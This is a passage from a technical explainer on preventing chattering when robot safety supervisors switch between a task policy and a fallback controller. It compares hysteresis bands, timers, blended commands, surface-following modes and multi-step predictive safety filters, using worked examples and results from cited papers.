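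2 × (largest error) / (slowest speed near the decision point).

Between −0.3 and 0.3, the slowest speed is 0.7, so this rule gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 seconds. That is longer than the 0.62 seconds needed because the point moves faster than 0.7 for most of the way.

De Priester and Sanfelice point out that a longer hold has drawbacks. The forecast takes more computation, and with a large μ the supervisor may keep a poor policy for longer. They recommend a μ larger than the fraction by which measurement errors can change a value. In the line example, the value of a policy falls from zero at its target to its lowest level at a distance of 2 units, so an error of 0.3 can change it by 15% of that level. Their simulation uses a μ of 0.1, which is smaller than this fraction.

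### Four targets in a plane

The second test has four targets in a plane and one policy for each. The penalty for distance from the nearest target now also rises and falls periodically across the plane, so the nearest target is not always the best choice and the boundaries between choices are irregular. De Priester and Sanfelice compared three supervisors with and without errors of 0.1 in each coordinate.

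The simplest rule chattered from at least one starting point even without errors, and with errors it sometimes failed to reach any target. A supervisor with a fixed 0.5-second timer worked from most starting points, but could get trapped between two regions, near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The forecasting supervisor, with μ = 0.15 and a maximum hold of 0.5 seconds, reached a target from every starting point tested.

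The forecast can only shorten a hold from its maximum length, so its advantage over the fixed timer must come from switching earlier, when holding for the full half second would have carried the state too far into another policy's region. The forecast offers no extra protection against errors where it shows no better alternative, such as near the middle of the line.

### What the guarantee assumes

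De Priester and Sanfelice prove that their supervisor has no Zeno executions, brings the system to one of the targets, and tolerates some positive amount of measurement error. The theorem does not give a value for that amount, and it depends on several assumptions.

The supervisor needs a model of the system to make its forecasts. This was easy to provide in both tests because the policy sets the velocity directly and the simulation used the same equations as the model. With a real robot, errors in the model would make some holds too long or too short, but the developers did not test this.

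Each policy must also bring the system to its own target from every state. This rules out the obstacle problem that motivated the earlier methods, since no smooth policy without memory can steer round an obstacle from every starting point. It also rules out most pairs of a task policy and a fallback. For example, the task policy of the robot near the wall never settles anywhere.

Finally, the theorem requires each policy's value to be highest at its own target and to fall steadily with distance from it. Even the line example violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover it. If the reward at each moment is minus the distance to the nearest target, the policy for the target at 1 has a value of about −0.32 at the midpoint but −0.23 at the other target, which is twice as far away. A point that starts at the other target loses little reward at first, and later losses count less. The periodic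 penalty makes the theorem unlikely to cover the plane example either. The supervisor succeeded in both examples, but the evidence for this is a small number of simulated paths rather than the proof.

### Evidence from real robots

The closest hardware evidence concerns a similar problem in large robot policies. These networks are often too slow to compute a new command at every control step, so they predict a series of commands, called a chunk, and the robot carries out part of it before the next chunk is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a robot whose current chunk passes above an obstacle while the next one passes below it. A sudden change between them makes the robot jerk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that this can happen even when both chunks are valid on their own.

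If the robot carries out more of each chunk, such changes become rarer, but it reacts more slowly to new information. Black and colleagues instead make each new chunk continue the old one. Their method fixes the commands that the robot will carry out while the network is computing, then generates the rest to fit. The old plan has less and less influence on later commands. It acts as a memory of the earlier choice that new observations can gradually override.

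The tests covered six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Comparing the method with three others took 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. Adding delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds slowed a robot that paused between chunks, but not one using the new method. With the added delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop triggered. These results show that consistency between successive choices matters on real machines, but nobody tampered with the observations, so they do not show how well it protects against attack.

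*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) builds the same continuity into the policy during training and reports extensive tests on real robots.

Holding a choice can also prolong a mistake. In real-robot tests, *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) found that a single spike of sensor noise could produce a poor chunk of actions that affected several later steps. A version that stored earlier chunks and could return to one of them succeeded much more often. A supervisor that holds a policy for half a second has the same weakness if the reading is badly wrong when it switches.

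*Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on the AICON framework, describes robots that chatter between two subgoals when both look almost equally promising. The remedy is to change subgoals only when the new one is better by a margin, smooth the commands, and use separate thresholds for entering and leaving an exploration mode. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, success stayed between 94% and 100% as the researchers varied the margin and other settings. Without noise, small repeating cycles could remain, but a little noise broke them.

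In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) used what they call hysteresis on a 6,000-kilogram robot with a learned motion planner. When the robot points almost exactly at its goal and is barely turning, the software stops it from accelerating into a new turn. The rule stores no earlier choice, so it is a dead zone rather than a band with two thresholds. In simulation, adding it to an already trained planner reduced the average number of heading reversals per run from 1.30 to 1.00. Adding a second rule that stops all turning close to the goal reduced the average to 0.60. The real robot finished within a few centimetres of its goals on asphalt and soft soil, but Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not run it without the dead zone, and the test area had no obstacles.

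## When does a timer, a blend or a longer forecast work better than a band?

A timer works better than a band when engineers can't predict how far the fallback will back the robot away, because the task policy regains control even if the robot stops short of a return threshold. A blend works better when the machine can safely follow commands between those of the two controllers. A longer forecast works better when engineers have a good model of the machine and can compute the task policy's future commands. Timers, like bands, only slow the switching, whereas a blend or a forecast can remove most of it. None of these frees a stalled robot, but a separate controller that follows the switching surface can.

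### Waiting before control returns

The simplest timer keeps the fallback in control for a fixed time after each takeover. For the robot near the wall, a wait of 0.3 seconds has the same effect as the 0.6-metre band, because the fallback retreats at 2 metres per second. In general, the robot moves bT from the threshold during a wait of T, and the task policy takes bT/a to bring it back. A full cycle therefore lasts T(1 + b/a), and the fallback's share of the time is a/(a + b), as with a band.

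The two methods differ when the fallback does not retreat as the designer expected.

| Fallback | Position after a 0.3-second wait | Time until the next takeover | Time needed to cross a 0.6-metre band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreats at 2 m/s | −0.6 m | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Retreats at 0.5 m/s | −0.15 m | 0.15 s | 1.2 s |
| Retreats at 2 m/s, then stops at x = −0.05 | −0.05 m | 0.05 s | never crosses it |

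In the last row, the wait adds almost no margin. Control switches about 340 times a minute, and the fallback drives 86% of the time. The timer still limits takeovers to one every 0.3 seconds, even if random pushes have no maximum speed.

A more conservative timer starts only once the risk is acceptable again. Sprague and Ögren (2023) describe one in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*. Behaviour trees choose among controllers by checking conditions in a fixed order. Theirs contains a learned controller, a second controller that reduces risk, and a model-based controller that is slower but certain to finish the task. The learned controller runs while the risk is acceptable, and the second controller takes over when it is not. To prevent chattering, the learned controller regains control only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds.

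This rule protects well against brief sensor errors. In the earlier example, a robot is exactly at the takeover threshold and takes 100 independent readings a second, half of which wrongly place it on the safe side. A 0.3-second timer would return control only after 30 such readings in a row, which happens about once every eight months, compared with once every 7 seconds for a band three standard deviations wide. The timer doesn't give this protection against sensor errors that last 0.3 seconds or more.

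Sprague and Ögren implement the timer as a counter. In each time step, the counter rises by the step's length divided by T if the risk is acceptable and resets to 0 otherwise. The learned controller may take control once the counter reaches 1. As printed, the formula also resets the counter one step after it reaches 1, so the learned controller would get only one step at a time. The counter should stay at 1 until the risk becomes too high.

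Sprague and Ögren prove that the tree still finishes its task with the timer. The timer only transfers some states from the learned controller to the one that reduces risk, and the proof treats these two as a group. The proof also relies on a time limit, after which the model-based controller takes over permanently and any chattering ends. With a limit of 10 seconds and a wait of 0.3 seconds, for example, there can be at most 34 takeovers. Sprague and Ögren did not test the timer in an experiment.

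Their earlier paper, *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018), combined the time limit with a band. In simulation, a cart had to swing a pendulum upright. If the cart strayed too far from the centre, an emergency controller took over until the cart was almost at rest near the centre. The neural network alone completed the swing in 10.25 seconds, the model-based controller in 20.16, and the full behavior tree in 14.79. One of the plotted runs used a time limit of 10 seconds. If the same limit applied in this comparison, it interrupted the network a quarter of a second before the swing was complete, and the tree lost almost half of the time the network alone saved over the model-based controller.

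A timer may delay the return of control to the task policy, but it must not delay a takeover by the fallback. If the task policy had to keep control for at least 0.3 seconds, it could carry the robot 0.3 metres past the takeover threshold, possibly to a place from which the fallback cannot recover. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* rejects a minimum time in each mode because it would not keep the paper's supervisor safe. To use such a minimum, a designer has to move the takeover threshold back by 0.3 metres, or return control only where no command could cause harm within 0.3 seconds. The forecast-based timer of de Priester and Sanfelice can hold any of its policies because each leads to a target, but a task policy near a wall is not guaranteed to do so.

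### Blending the two commands

A blend replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Suppose the fallback's weight in the robot's command rises evenly from 0 at x = −0.6 to 1 at x = 0. If the velocity is affine in the command, mixing the commands also mixes the velocities. With a fallback weight of w, the robot moves towards the wall at

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

This is zero when w = 1/3, which happens at x = −0.4. The fallback has more weight closer to the wall and pushes the robot back, while the task policy brings it closer if it is further away. The robot therefore settles at x = −0.4 and advances at 2/3 of a metre per second, the sliding velocity, without any switches.

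With the fallback that retraces the robot's path, the average velocity is zero at the same weight, so the robot stops at −0.4 and stays there. The blend removes the chattering but not the stall. It may also make the stall harder to notice, because the motors are quiet and the supervisor logs no takeovers.

A real supervisor updates the weight at intervals, which limits how thin the blending layer can be. With a layer of width d and a period of 0.05 seconds, each update multiplies the robot's distance from its resting point by

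1 − 0.15/d.

For a 0.6-metre layer this factor is 0.75, so the robot settles smoothly. For 0.1 metres it is −0.5, so the robot overshoots each time but still settles. For 0.05 metres it is −2, so the swings grow until the weight reaches 0 or 1, and the robot zigzags much as it did with an abrupt switch. The robot settles only if the layer is wider than half the control period times the sum of the two speeds, which is 7.5 centimetres here. Any further delay requires a wider layer.

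A wide layer also reduces the effect of measurement errors. In the 0.6-metre layer, a 5-centimetre error changes the robot's speed by 0.25 metres per second, whereas at a single threshold the same error could change it by 3 metres per second.

The 2013 safety-preserving design uses such a blend for linear systems with disturbances. Its fallback is just strong enough to hold the state at the edge of the safe region against the worst possible disturbance. A milder disturbance can therefore cause more chattering. Suppose wind can push our robot towards the wall at up to 2 metres per second. At full strength, the wind exactly cancels the fallback's motion away from the wall, so the robot stays at the edge and the fallback keeps control. When the wind drops, the fallback moves the robot inwards, the task policy regains control, and the switching begins. In a simulation, rounding errors alone can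 start the switching.

With the blend, our robot settles where the fallback's weight is

(1 + wind speed)/3.

The weight reaches 1 only in the strongest wind, and even then the robot keeps slowing down as it approaches the edge. The supervisor therefore never has to switch completely to the fallback.

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* builds its safe region from ellipsoids and blends the task controller with the fallback according to a measure that rises from 0 at an ellipsoid's centre to 1 at its edge. In the paper's simulation of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the blend starts at 0.9, which confines it to the outer 5% of the ellipsoid's radius because the measure grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The task controller alone broke the safety limits after 1.8 seconds, whereas the supervised quadrotor stayed within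 them for the required 2 seconds. The paper does not compare the blended supervisor with the same supervisor without the blend, so the test does not measure how much chattering the blend prevented.

The blend needs no new safety proof in this design, because the supervisor already allows any command the actuators can carry out inside the safe region, including a mixture, and the fallback has full control at the edge. But the proof covers only safety, and a fixed mixture of two stabilising controllers can be unstable, as in Malmborg's example. And if the task policy passes an obstacle on the left while the fallback passes it on the right, an equal mixture heads straight for it.

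Sliding-mode control uses the same idea, called a boundary layer. In the earlier block example, the controller's extra force then changes linearly from +2 to −2 as z + v (distance plus velocity) rises from −0.1 to 0.1, instead of jumping at 0. If the unknown force d is constant, the block comes to rest 0.05d from the target instead of exactly on it. A thinner layer reduces this error, but a layer too thin for the control period brings the chattering back. A safety supervisor can usually use a wider layer, because it doesn't need to hold the robot exactly at the threshold.

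### A separate controller for the surface

Another way to avoid chattering is to give motion along the surface its own mode, as Egerstedt and colleagues did with their Nomad robot. Their extra mode followed the Filippov average of goal-seeking and obstacle avoidance. They preferred it to running both behaviours together so that they could analyse the robot as a hybrid automaton with one behaviour per mode. They plotted simulated runs so that all could start from exactly the same conditions, but they report that the same program also ran satisfactorily on the physical robot. *Behavior Based Robotics Using Hybrid Automata* (2000) proposes the same solution and discusses how to implement it.

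The mode needs accurate velocities or continual correction. In the wall example, it would move the robot along the surface at (0, 2/3). If the task policy approached the wall at 1.1 metres per second instead of 1, the robot would drift towards the wall under the same weights at about 0.07 metres per second, or 20 centimetres in 3 seconds. The supervisor therefore has to steer the robot back to the surface or let the fallback take over when the robot gets too close to the wall. It also needs a rule for leaving the mode when the task policy no longer pushes towards the wall. Each of these rules has a threshold that may need its own band.

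The main advantage of a separate mode is that it does not have to follow the average. With the fallback that retraces the robot's path, a mode that copied the average would stall too. A designer could instead make the robot follow the surface at (0, 1) to find a way round. This restores progress, which no band, timer or blend of the original commands can do here. However, engineers then have to design and verify a third controller, and know which direction along the surface leads to the goal.

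### Counting future corrections

A predictive safety filter changes the task policy's command instead of replacing it with a fallback's. At each time step, it searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a set of states where a known controller can hold it safely. The standard filter chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the task policy's command, and applies only that first command.

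A filter can cause chattering if it isn't designed to avoid large corrections later. It lets the system approach a limit quickly, then corrects the command sharply. Once the system is clear, the task policy drives it back towards the limit.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, also count future corrections. Their filter minimises

the sum, over the next M steps, of (step's weight) × (task policy's command − filtered command)².

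With M = 1, this is the standard filter. In their tests, each step's weight was 0.85 times that of the step before.

Squaring the corrections penalises one large correction more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the next five commands need a total correction of 10 units. If we ignore the weights, making the whole correction in the last step gives a penalty of 10² = 100, but correcting each command by 2 units gives 5 × 2² = 20. The standard filter counts only the first step, so it can postpone the correction without penalty.

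The filter predicts the task policy's future commands by running the policy on a model of the system for M steps. This works for a neural network, even one that engineers don't understand, because they can run it at will, but it doesn't work for a human operator. The prediction leaves out the filter's own corrections, so it becomes less accurate the more the filter intervenes.

The team tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone. The drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter kept it within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 metres per second. The next table gives averages over five flights per filter. The variation in commands is how much the commands changed from step to step over the whole flight.

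| Filter | Variation in commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| Standard, M = 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |
| Standard, with a penalty for changing the command | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |

With M = 10, a forecast of 0.4 seconds, the drone's swings near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, a factor of 4.5. The filter intervened in 39% of the steps instead of 15%, but its corrections were gentler. An engineer who only counted interventions would therefore conclude that the filter had become worse.

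The last row shows an older remedy that penalises any change in the command. It reduced the variation by about half but also altered commands that were already safe. In a simulation with a fast but harmless path, it pulled the system well away from that path, while the other filters did not intervene.

These flights used a standard linear controller as the task policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested learned policies only in simulation, on a cart balancing a pole. There, the new filter reduced the variation in commands by up to 73% compared with the standard filter. They selected starting points from which the standard filter could keep the system within its limits, so the test doesn't show whether the new filter is safer. With M = 10, each search took about 60% longer.

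Their theorem guarantees that if the filter can find a safe sequence at the start, it can find one at every later step. It does not guarantee less chattering. The proof takes the previous sequence, drops the command already carried out, and adds a command from the controller that holds the system safely at the end. This works whatever the filter minimises, so the guarantee is the same for M = 1 and M = 10. The theorem also assumes a known limit on the model's error. The team estimated this limit from the largest error observed in trial runs, and a larger error in flight would invalidate the guarantee.

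The forecast helps here because the filter can adjust the command gradually. Gatekeeper also uses a longer forecast, but it can only switch between the task policy and the fallback, so in the wall example it chattered as fast as a one-step check.

### A window that remembers past errors

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, studied chattering in a filter for machines whose properties, such as mass, are partly unknown. The controller learns these properties during operation.

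The filter blends two corrections. Far from the edge of the safe region, it uses one that assumes the learning has succeeded. Close to the edge, it uses a more cautious one that is safe for any possible values of the unknown properties. In a window between the two, the weight shifts evenly from one correction to the other. Accurate control requires a thin window very close to the edge. But when the window is thin, the cautious correction can push the machine straight back across it, and the chattering returns.

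Fisher and colleagues therefore make the window's width depend on the tracking error, the difference between the machine's actual motion and the motion the controller predicted. The width moves towards three times this error, growing quickly and shrinking slowly. In their first simulation, it closed most of the gap in about 0.01 seconds when growing but took about 2 seconds when shrinking. They compare this to a smoothed form of hysteresis, because the filter stays cautious for a while after a large error.

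In one simulation, a mass on a spring had a planned path that led into a pillar. The filter kept the mass clear of the pillar, but its commands still chattered late in the run, when the error was small and the window thin. The controller updated its command 100 times a second, and the weight could change from 0 to 1 between two updates. Shorter time steps removed the chattering, as did using measurements to narrow the range of possible values for the unknown properties.

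The earlier calculation for a blend suggests why both remedies work. The layer must be much wider than the control period times the difference between the two velocities. Shorter steps reduce the period, and better knowledge of the machine reduces the difference between the ordinary and the cautious correction.

The safety proof holds for any window width that follows a few simple rules, so a poor choice can cause chattering without making the ideal system unsafe. Fisher and colleagues set the widening and narrowing rates by hand and left a systematic way to choose them for future work. Their second method, which keeps the planned motion further from the edge of the safe region while the tracking error is large, did not chatter in the same simulations. However, it requires engineers to know how strongly the machine responds to commands, and it does not work if the safe region has passages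 too narrow for the initial uncertainty.

### Comparing the methods

Timers and bands are the easiest methods to add to an existing Simplex supervisor because they don't require predicting what the task policy would do next. They also leave the fallback's command unchanged, so a proof about the fallback still applies while the fallback is in control. The other methods can give smoother motion but require more knowledge or an additional controller.

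| Method | What the designer must know | What remains guaranteed | Delay or caution it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | largest measurement error, and how far the fallback retreats | a minimum time between switches, if the speed is limited | the fallback drives across the whole band |
| Timer on the return | how far the fallback retreats during the wait | a minimum time between takeovers | the fallback drives for at least the set time |
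| Blend | that mixed commands are acceptable | safety, if any command is allowed inside the edge | the task policy loses influence before the edge |
| Surface-following mode | both velocities at the surface, or a safe route along it | nothing until engineers have verified the new mode | time spent following the surface |
| Multi-step filter | the task policy's future commands, and a model with limited error | the same safety limits as with the standard filter | earlier and more frequent corrections |
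| Error-based filter | limits on the machine's unknown properties | safety for any permitted window width | extra caution for a while after large errors |
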